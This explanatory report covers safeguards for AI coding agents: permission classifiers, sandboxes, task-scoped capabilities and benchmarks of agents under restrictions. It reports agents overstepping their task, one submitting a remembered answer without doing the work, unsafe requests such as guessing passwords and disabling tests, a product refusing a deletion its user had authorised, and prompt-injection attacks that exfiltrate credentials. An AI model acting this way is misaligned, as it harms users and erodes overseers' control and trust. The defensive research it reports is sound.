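Developers can also set a limit in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to deploy anything. The classifier then blocks deployments, but it rereads the conversation each time to find the limit, so summarizing the conversation can remove it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for limits that must always hold.

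### How many dangerous actions get through?

Anthropic has published results from several tests of the classifier.

| Published | What the classifier reviewed | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Tool calls from Anthropic employees' ordinary work | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| March 2026 | Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| March 2026 | Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
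| August 2026 | Dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. The two tests used different kinds of action, so the fall from 17% to 11% isn't evidence that the classifier improved.

Much of the 17% comes from a choice to block fewer harmless calls. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but let more of the overeager actions through.

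Better evidence of improvement comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that attacked auto mode with artificial examples. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to fit those.

Two other results in the August announcement are weaker evidence than they look. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, so the two groups may have differed in their users and tasks. In a separate test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts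 on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

Auto mode did much worse when independent researchers made the scope unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting a service, and placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, or 81%.

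Part of this happened because the classifier never received 51 of the unsafe actions, which were edits inside the project. Of the 91 unsafe actions it reviewed, the classifier allowed 64 (70%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (32%).

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be ambiguous. They also ran the test in April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Files in the project folder stood in for real job queues and storage, so editing a file counted as changing a live system. In most projects, editing a file doesn't change a live system, but in `infra` it comes close. An edit to `infra/production/servers.conf` in a session started in `infra` would skip the classifier, and the next deployment could apply it.

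### Why apparent intent is a weak test

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the history on a shared server. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that helped more than it harmed.

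A user can also explicitly request something they don't want. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, before auto mode's release, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a plausible work request, and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a check against the user's apparent intent would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic has since instructed the classifier to block attempts to send secrets outside, even at the user's request.

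Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, found a similar weakness in auto mode itself. When they put the instruction to make a tool call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. In their main test, they put the instruction elsewhere and presented calls that a task didn't need, drawn from 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work. Auto mode allowed 30% of these calls, weighted by the harm each could do, while four research systems in their standard configurations allowed 8% to 13%.

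Auto mode also refused fewer of a set of legitimate calls, at most 2.5% compared with 5% to 40% for the other systems. It aims to stop harmful actions, and an unnecessary call isn't always one the user would forbid. The result therefore shows how loosely auto mode restricts an agent to its task, not how often it permits damage.

Models can judge permission well when they have a written policy. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave several models (none of them Claude) 1,215 requests, along with the access policy and the facts needed to apply it. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, decided 99.1% correctly, with one wrong approval. Requiring a second model to agree removed that error but rejected 171 valid requests that the first had allowed. For a coding agent, a clearer statement of what the task permits may therefore help more than another reviewer, but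 developers rarely write such a statement.

### Can a classifier be a security boundary?

A security boundary has to hold against someone who keeps trying to get past it. If a classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and its errors were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed with probability

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43.

A classifier that blocks one action will probably block a similar one, so in practice its errors are not independent. But an attacker can search for the kind of action it misses.

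When auto mode launched in March, Willison objected that AI-based protections are non-deterministic and said he trusted a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access far more. In August, he accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Later that month, an outside researcher got past auto mode. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with the researcher that only a sandbox is safe where an attacker might be involved.

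*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the researcher auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is operating system isolation together with limits on network access. In May, Anthropic had called auto mode one layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one".

The disagreement is therefore mostly about defaults. Anthropic turned auto mode on for most users but left Claude Code's sandbox off, so many sessions run in auto mode without a sandbox. Anthropic's study of testers supports the view that these users would otherwise approve nearly everything. That is a reason to prefer auto mode to manual prompts, but it doesn't justify leaving the sandbox off.

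A sandbox also has gaps, because it allows any permitted action whether or not the user wants it. Claude Cowork's network limits had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own servers. An outside report showed that planted instructions could make Claude upload a user's files through that permitted address to an attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carried the session's own token. A classifier might catch some of these actions, so it is worth having inside a sandbox. It is a poor choice as the only safeguard for a production database, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

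## Can authority be tied to the task instead of the folder?

Auto mode checks an action after the agent has proposed it, and by then the agent may already have read planted text. A harness could instead determine what a task needs before the agent reads any project files, and block everything else. It could also give each subagent only the part of that authority its own job requires.

### Offering a tool and authorising a call

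Many developers limit an agent by choosing which tools to offer it. A customer-service agent might have a refund tool but no tool for changing prices. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this capability gating, using "capability" more loosely than Dennis and Van Horn did. Gating decides whether the agent can issue refunds at all, but deciding whether it may refund a particular amount to a particular customer requires per-call authorisation. Checking a call's format can't replace that authorisation, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's.

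Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of two toolkits for building agents, LangChain with LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers choose which tools to offer, but by default none checked the values in a call against a policy before running it. LlamaIndex confirmed that the tool existed and then passed on whatever values the model had written. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a payout to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's checking program refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list.

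The audit covers defaults only. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's servers may apply others that the public code does not show.

Claude Code's path rules authorise individual calls, since they cover the file as well as the tool. But a developer usually writes them for a project, so they don't reflect what a particular task needs.

### How CapScope assigns authority

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe CapScope, a system that assigns authority for each task and each agent. They built it on Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. In CapScope, a capability is a pair

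c = (e, φ),

where e is an effect (reading a file, writing a file or running a command) and φ is a condition on the arguments. A capability covers a tool call if the call has effect e and its arguments satisfy φ. For files, the condition is that the canonical path lies at or below a certain folder. For commands, CapScope splits a compound command into its parts and checks each one against a list of permitted programs and arguments. A capability for running the tests therefore doesn't cover a test command with something else attached.

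CapScope has one rule for creating capabilities, one for narrowing them and one for using them. The creation rule, Mint, normally applies once, at the start of the task. A language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and proposes the capabilities the whole task will need. Ordinary code validates the proposal and fixes it as the ceiling on the task's capabilities. At that point no agent has read a file or run a command, so text planted inside the project's files cannot influence the ceiling.

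The narrowing rule, Derive, applies when an agent delegates work. The agent requests a set of capabilities C′ for the subagent, and the harness fills in any that the subagent's role obviously requires. If D is the ceiling, the subagent receives

{c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ≼ c for some c ∈ D},

where c′ ≼ c means that both have the same effect and that c allows everything c′ allows. The harness drops any request that goes beyond the ceiling. A subagent that delegates further can pass on only what it holds itself.

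Under the last rule, Invoke, the harness runs a tool call only if the calling agent has a capability that covers it. The harness keeps each agent's capabilities outside the model's text, so the model can issue tool calls but cannot add to its own authority.

### A test runner that cannot edit source code

Suppose the developer asks for the rounding error in `shop` to be fixed. The main agent, or orchestrator, has one subagent run the tests and another edit the code. CapScope might divide the authority like this:

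| | Can read | Can write | Can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for the task | All of `shop` | `shop/src` | The tests and a type checker |
| Test runner | `shop/tests` | Nothing | The tests |
| Patcher | `shop/src` | `shop/src/prices.py` | Nothing |

Someone has planted an instruction in a test file, and it appears in the output when the runner runs the tests. The instruction is to replace the store's signing key in the source file that holds it, which would let an attacker forge logins. If the runner follows the instruction and requests the edit, the harness blocks it because the runner has no capability to write anything.

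A deny list would probably miss this edit, since the target is an ordinary source file. A single policy for the whole task would miss it too, because it has to let the patcher write in `shop/src` and would give the runner the same permission.

In CapScope, the model still names files in text, and the harness checks whether that agent has a matching right. Hardy wanted a file's name and the right to use it to be joined. Because CapScope keeps them separate, Bouras and colleagues call it a reference monitor, a program that checks every access, and not a true capability system. An agent with several rights can still use the wrong one. CapScope protects mainly by giving the agents that read untrusted text fewer rights to misuse.

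### What happened in 300 runs?

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. In each run they planted a request in one of five places: a README file, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a comment in the source code or the output of the tests. The request was for something plausible that the repair did not need, such as running one of the project's own utilities. They compared four ways of granting authority and ran each combination three times, which makes

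4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs.

Every run used the same model, qwen3.5-flash, and the same four agents: an orchestrator, a test runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests.

| How the agents got their authority | Planted action took effect | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of denied hazards | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
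| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it covered familiar dangers, such as reading secrets files, while the planted actions were ordinary project work. The shared policy is the most useful comparison because it also came from the task description before the agents read any planted text. The drop from 33 to 3 therefore suggests that dividing authority between agents produced most of the benefit.

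CapScope did not make the model harder to mislead. The model proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and the harness allowed it in three of those.

All three involved AGENTS.md, which loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways a planted action can still succeed. A capability may be broader than the job needs, such as permission to write in a whole folder when one file would do. Planted text can also influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that the harness grants what the attacker wants. Either way, the action must still fall within the task's ceiling.

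Only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs failed because the ceiling left out permission to write the file that needed fixing. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit but the orchestrator never passed it to the patcher. In the remaining three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time. The mean time was more than double that under ambient authority, partly because the model often repeated requests that had been refused.

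These results come from small repairs with a single model. Bouras and colleagues expect that longer jobs, such as large restructurings, could need more permissions that nobody predicted.

CapScope also needs other safeguards. Running the tests executes the project's code, which may be untrusted, so the test process still needs a sandbox. CapScope doesn't fully confine reading either, because it always permits search and listing commands, which can read files outside the folder in an agent's read capability. In the example, the runner could search `infra/.env`. If the planted text is in `prices.py` itself, the patcher will read it while it has permission to change that file.

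### Credentials for one environment

CapScope's capabilities cover files and commands, so permission to run a database program may cover both the test and the production database. The developer can instead give the agent a short-lived credential that only the test system accepts. If the agent then connects to production by mistake, the production server rejects the credential, regardless of which folder the agent is in or how it writes the command.

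In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) apply this idea to every tool call. Their system issues a signed token for one agent, session, action and resource, with a time limit and a maximum number of calls. A gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In their banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.

AgentCap also tracks where important arguments came from. It rejects a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted content, but allows it if the user named the recipient. On two sets of prompt injection tests, no attack succeeded against agents that used GPT-5.4 with AgentCap. Because the researchers wrote well-fitted policies for those tests themselves, the result doesn't show how well a busy developer would write one.

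The proxy that keeps the user's GitHub token out of Anthropic's cloud sessions also limits what the agent can do with that token. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy can check, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the branch set for the session, and that it adds the real token only after this check. Whether the agent can push therefore depends on the branch, not the code's folder.

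Limited credentials also help in the earlier example, where an agent compares two databases and then deletes old records from the test copy. The developer could give the agent a read-only credential for production and a separate one for test that allows changes. With those credentials, the agent couldn't delete production records even if an error message misled it, though it could still delete the wrong test records. The developer must also keep the full production credentials out of the agent's reach, since an agent that is denied access may look for other credentials.

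### Narrowing a token for a subagent

An orchestrator may want to give a subagent a weaker credential than its own. This is difficult with OAuth, the most common standard for giving programs access to online services. *AIP* (2026) points out that only the server that issues an OAuth token can narrow it. The orchestrator has to either ask that server for a new token each time it delegates or hand over its own token unchanged.

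Macaroons are tokens that any holder can narrow. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use them to pass authority between agents. The construction relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key with some text to produce a code, from which nobody can feasibly work out the key. For a task on the test database, the codes might be

s₀ = HMAC(secret, "task 123")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "database = test")

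s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read").

The issuing server keeps the secret and gives the orchestrator s₁ with the first two pieces of text. To make a read-only token, the orchestrator adds the third piece, computes s₂ and gives the subagent only s₂ and the text. The subagent can add restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove "operation = read" because it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. To check the token, the server recomputes the chain from its secret. Veski and colleagues found that narrowing a token this way was about 30 times faster than requesting a new one.

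This prevents a subagent from widening its authority, but nothing forces the orchestrator to narrow the token before passing it on. AgentCap's rules have the same gap. If a, r, b, t and d are a token's action, resource, number of calls, expiry time and remaining levels of delegation, a delegated token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, t′ ≤ t and d′ < d.

A subagent can therefore receive everything its parent has except one level of delegation.

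Some products set a subagent's limits in advance. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), OpenCode has several types of subagent, such as planning and building, and its harness enforces different tool permissions for each. The model picks the type but can't change what that type may do. This takes less work than deriving permissions for every task, but the permissions are set for a kind of job rather than for the particular files involved.

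### Can anyone predict what a task needs?

The main objection to task-based authority is that nobody knows at the start what a task will require. The rounding error may turn out to be in a shared library or in `infra`.

Authority can be tied to the task when the request determines exactly what should happen. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such requests called PAuth. If a user asks to transfer a quarter of a $400 balance, PAuth authorises a transfer of $100 to the named recipient and nothing else. In the paper's tests, it accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. But PAuth is designed for unambiguous requests, and "fix the rounding error" does not determine which lines to change.

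Models often predict the wrong permissions when a request is less specific. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested two models on 100 descriptions of office tasks. Each model had to choose from 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

| Model | Tasks missing a permission they needed | Tasks given a permission they did not need |
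|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with six examples | 11% | 42% |
| A much smaller model trained for the job | 21% | 23% |

Neither met Noyan's own standard for real use, which was that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a permission they need. Choosing files could be harder than choosing among 15 permissions. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduced a test of 120 terminal tasks in which a model had to predict which files it would need to read, write or run. Even leading models withheld access that a task required and granted access that it did not, according to a summary in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

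A person could write the policy instead, and Mellafe Zuvic insists that a model write no part of it, even in advance. CapScope breaks this rule because a model proposes the ceiling. The justification is that the model has read only the request and the file names, but Bouras and colleagues did not test instructions planted in file names. The strict rule is practical for payments, where a list of approved accounts changes slowly, but a developer who gives an agent a new task every hour is unlikely to write a new policy each time.

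When CapScope refuses an action because a permission is missing, the harness can show the action to the user. If the user approves it, the Mint rule creates one new capability. The model can't approve its own request. Bouras and colleagues turned this feature off in their experiment, so their results don't show how often approval would be needed or how well people would answer.

A similar system gives some indication. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write a policy for each task and update it as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

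A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent requires approval for any policy update that allows something new. In tests with GPT-4o, only 6% of updates needed approval. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, even when the system approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

An approval can still be a mistake. Shi and colleagues point out that honest and malicious reasons for expanding a policy both reach the agent through the output of its tools. A user who reads "the tests need write access to `infra`" may not know whether the reason is honest. Like trust dialogs, requests to expand a policy should be much rarer than ordinary permission prompts, but none of these studies tested whether people read them more carefully.

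Added permissions also accumulate if nobody withdraws them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, which removes an extra permission when the step that justified it ends, such as when the tests pass. In ten trials where an agent tried to reuse such a permission after the step had ended, Portico refused every attempt, while a version that never withdrew permissions allowed them all. Portico grants only extra permissions that someone has declared possible in a contract for the task, so it reduces but doesn't remove the need to predict what the task might require.

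A developer may find it easier to describe the limits of a task than to list its files. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 143 actions in which Claude Code, Codex or Qwen Code went beyond its task. In 132 of them, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. The products' automatic checkers wrongly approved between 67% and 92% of the 143 actions. That fell to between 8% and 26% when the researchers added a short statement to each request, typically naming the permitted environment, owner and software component. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

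Yang and colleagues wrote the statements from the test's answer key, so statements written by a developer would probably be less complete. A developer may not be able to predict which files a rounding error involves, but will still know that fixing it doesn't require the production database. A sensible policy could therefore restrict the agent to one environment from the start, with a credential that works only there, and let the user approve extra files as needed.

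## What happens to an agent's work when limits are enforced?

Limits that prevent damage can also hinder legitimate work. CapScope's agents, for example, completed slightly fewer repairs than agents with ambient authority. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect across many more tasks and models. Its benchmark, Boundary-Bench, gives agents the same tasks under increasingly strict limits and records how many they complete and how much the attempts cost.

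### Twelve agents under three policies

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 jobs that an agent does from a command line, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Davidovich and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a model and a harness. Each pairing tried every task three times under each policy, so each policy had

12 × 89 × 3 = 3,204 runs.

| Policy | User account | Network | Where the agent can write |
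|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Administrator | Open | Anywhere |
| Non-root | Ordinary user | Open | Wherever that user can |
| Strictest | Ordinary user with no way to gain further rights | 205 approved domains and the harness maker's own | The workspace, temporary folders and the harness's own folders |

The operating system enforces these limits, and every program the agent starts inherits them.

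Under the strictest policy, the success rate of every pairing fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost rose, by 16% to 167.3%. The table shows six of the twelve pairings.

| Model and harness | Success, control | Success, strictest | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | −9.7 points | +29% |
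| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 65.2% | −12.3 points | +35% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 54.7% | −17.6 points | +47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most, from about $46 to $123 for one pass through all the tasks. Scores from unrestricted tests can mislead a company that plans to restrict its agents. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex beat Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code by about four points under the control policy, but both scored 63.3% under the strictest policy.

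Most of the lost success came from taking away administrator rights. Averaged over the twelve pairings, success fell from 73.7% under the control policy to 61.4% under the non-root policy and 59.4% under the strictest. The last drop may be small partly because an ordinary user already can't write to most system folders. A developer's agent usually runs under an ordinary account, so turning on a sandbox may reduce its success by less than the full 14.3 points.

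Small differences between pairings may be due to chance, since each pairing had only three attempts at a task and Davidovich and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the changes. The results also don't separate the effect of a model from that of its harness. Grok 4.5 lost 13.9 points in Codex, almost twice as much as in Grok Build. The researchers used a single benchmark, and their strictest policy tightens limits on the network, files and user rights together, so the results don't show the effect of each limit. The policy restricts writing files but not reading them, so the study doesn't show how hiding credentials or a second project would affect agents' work. The researchers also didn't measure how much harm the limits prevent.

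### Tasks that nobody could do within the policy

A strict enough policy can make a task impossible, and failing such a task is not evidence of an agent's ability. Davidovich and colleagues therefore checked every task under the strictest policy. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 tasks, and for another 32 they wrote a new solution that followed the policy. The remaining seven were impossible. Six required the agent to write in folders that the policy made read-only, and one needed a data file from a website that wasn't on the approved list.

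Without those seven tasks, the average loss of success falls from 14.3 points to 8.6. Some of the remaining loss came from faulty scoring. In one task, agents built the database program SQLite in their workspace, but the automatic check looked only where an administrator would have installed it, and all 36 attempts failed. When the researchers changed the check to accept the workspace too, 80.6% passed. With this and similar corrections, the average loss on the 82 possible tasks is 7.4 points.

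About 84% of the extra failures were on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and each attempt cost about 2.6 times as much on average. On the other 50 tasks, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be noise. Before restricting an agent, a team could therefore run the project's usual build and test scripts under the new limits. If the scripts fail, the agent will probably struggle too.

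### Retrying, finding another route or giving up

The agents rarely gave up. The next table shows how runs ended on the 82 possible tasks. A timeout is a run that used at least 95% of its allotted time.

| Policy | Succeeded | Timed out | Finished with a wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

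The type of failure depended on the pairing. Models running in Terminus-2, a harness that works with many models, accounted for most of the extra timeouts. In the Codex pairings, almost all the extra failures were wrong solutions that the agent finished in time.

To find out why costs rose, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, 100 times each under the control policy and 100 times each under the strictest. Under the strictest policy, success stayed at about 84% on a task that involved compiling a C compiler, but fell from 90% to 29% on one that involved training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both. The researchers read the 200 restricted runs and attributed 97% of the increase to workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data.

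These workarounds stayed within the policy. The same persistence would help a developer whose sandbox blocks system-wide installation, because the agent could install the package inside `shop` instead. But persistence can also lead an agent to submit a result without doing the work. In 13 runs of the impossible data-file task, agents passed by submitting the expected number. In one of these runs, the agent's request for the file had failed and it had made no successful calculation, so it may have remembered the answer from training. An agent that answered from memory on a private project would probably be wrong.

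Agents also retried blocked network requests. Among the 2,051 restricted runs with complete records, 675 included at least one blocked action. Runs that met a blocked network address averaged 10.5 network refusals, and about 62% of all network refusals were for a destination the same run had already tried. Some of these retries came from package installers, which automatically repeat failed downloads. The records contain no repeated attempts after read-only folder or forbidden operation errors, which look more final.

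### Why a refusal can look like a fault

In Boundary-Bench, the agent is not told that a policy exists and sees only ordinary system errors, which can have several causes. When the policy blocks a website, the agent gets the same error code that the site itself might send to a visitor without access. A folder may be read-only because of a deliberate limit or a damaged disk. The agent should retry after a brief outage, repair a fault it is allowed to repair, and stop or ask when someone has deliberately blocked the action.

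People have the same difficulty. *Sandbox troubleshooting*, part of Apache Magpie's project documentation, warns that an over-restrictive sandbox breaks legitimate work "in ways that look like unrelated bugs". Its example is an error reporting that an address is already in use. A developer or agent might spend an hour looking for another program using that address, when the sandbox caused the error.

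Agents often keep working even when the evidence is clear that they need outside help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs that were solvable until the researchers introduced a fault, such as making the source code read-only. When only outside help could fix the fault, the agents had enough evidence to recognise this after about 7.5 steps on average. The researchers then compared runs with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person.

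| After the evidence was sufficient | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that exhausted their budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. The tool came with instructions on when to use it, so the improvement can't be credited to the tool alone. The tool also led to some premature requests for help. In ten runs, an agent handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared if the agent had retried.

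In Boundary-Bench, agents were right to keep trying on the 82 tasks that had a permitted route and wrong to on the seven that were impossible. An agent told to stop at the first error would have missed the permitted routes, and one told never to stop would waste its budget on the impossible tasks. To decide whether to continue, an agent needs information about whether the error comes from a policy and whether anyone can grant an exception.

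Two experiments outside coding suggest that explaining a refusal helps agents recover. *MetaPermit* (2026) compared three kinds of refusal in 70 test cases that included prompt injection attacks. Agents completed the user's task in 50% of the refused cases when the refusal explained which condition had failed, 32.5% after a generic message and 35% after no message. With explanations, agents were also less likely to be refused again, and no attack succeeded. The comparison used one model and few cases, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In customer-service tasks, *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) found that agents recovered from 48 blocked actions when the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, but from only 34 after a bare refusal.

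### Needed limits and badly scoped ones

A failed task doesn't by itself show that a limit was wrong. Suppose the agent in `shop` must update the server scripts in `infra` so the store can use a larger database. The sandbox needs to block the production credentials to protect customers, and the agent can still write the scripts without them. If the sandbox blocks all of `infra`, the agent can't do what the developer asked, however capable it is. That limit is too broad for this task, although it would suit a session that only fixes the rounding error.

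Boundary-Bench's network policy shows how the scope of permissions affects the measured loss of work, though the benchmark doesn't test access to a second repository. The benchmark's solutions for 36 tasks used outside websites, across 30 domains. Nine were already on the approved list, and Davidovich and colleagues deliberately left off the other 21 to avoid fitting the policy to the tasks. This makes the benchmark fairer, but a company could reasonably approve the sites its projects depend on and might then lose less work.

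Loosening a limit can also remove the protection it gave. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a restrictive sandbox on agents that had to do jobs such as uploading a report. They observed no harm from attacks, but the agents completed only 6 of 8 legitimate tasks in one set of runs and 12 of 24 in another. Letting a program outside the sandbox send approved requests restored the uploads, but it also sent secrets that agents had added because of planted instructions. The researchers then specified exactly what the agent could publish. In a small follow-up test, this blocked both attacks but rejected two harmless reports because of their formatting. After the researchers allowed for differences in formatting, both reports went through and both attacks still failed. With so few runs, the result is only an illustration, but the researchers improved the rule by describing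 the permitted upload more precisely, without opening the network further.

A team can also test whether a task needs a permission. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent once with all the permissions that a project's instruction file requests, then again with one removed. If the work passes the same tests both times, the task can be done without that permission. The paper uses this method to detect malicious instruction files. It flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and three of the 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file. The same comparison could show that the database change needs write access to one folder in `infra` and no access to the credentials. The result applies only to the tested task, and a failed run is weaker evidence than a successful one because agents sometimes fail by chance.

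### How refusals lead to broader grants

When a badly scoped limit blocks a developer's task, the quickest fix often grants far more access than the task requires. In the example, the agent needs to write in one folder of `infra`. If the developer instead lets the failed command run outside the sandbox, the command can reach everything the developer's account can, including the production credentials. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a default in which the agent can ask to run a command directly on the user's computer when it can't run inside the sandbox. The user still has to approve, but approval removes the sandbox for that command when access to one more folder might have been enough.

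Cursor has faced pressure both to tighten its agents' permissions and to loosen them. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that users' lists of permitted commands had often been too broad, so version 2.0 introduced a sandbox that runs commands automatically without network access. Some users then found that ordinary work failed. In the forum thread *Cursor Puts itself in more restrictive Sandbox mode*, one user described commands that failed in the sandbox but usually worked when the agent retried them "with elevated permissions". In another thread, *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying*, a reply to a complaint about Git commands suggested switching back to the older lists. These are individual reports about versions from around late 2025, so they show how some users responded to the sandbox but not how many did.

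Settings can also become more permissive one small fix at a time. Apache Magpie lists a settings change for each sandbox problem it covers, and asks for a one-line reason with every change. Recording the reason makes it easier to withdraw access later, but someone still has to do it. Automatic fixes are riskier. *AC4A* (2026) describes a mode in which a model works out which permission is missing, grants it and lets the agent retry, and warns that this provides no security beyond a record of what the model granted.

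Sometimes the user has no way to approve only the action that was blocked. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examines 30 public reports of people losing control of coding agents. In three of them, the product blocked something the user had clearly authorised. Users of Codex's desktop app had chosen full access and told it never to ask for approval, yet it refused to delete files they had selected. It displayed only "blocked by policy", without naming the rule or offering a way to approve the deletion. Yan chose well-documented incidents, so three in 30 doesn't show how often this happens.

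Yan recommends that a refusal give a stable reason and let the user approve exactly the blocked action. For the agent in `shop`, the prompt could name the folder in `infra` and offer write access to it until the session ends. The developer would then not need to turn off the sandbox to change one script.
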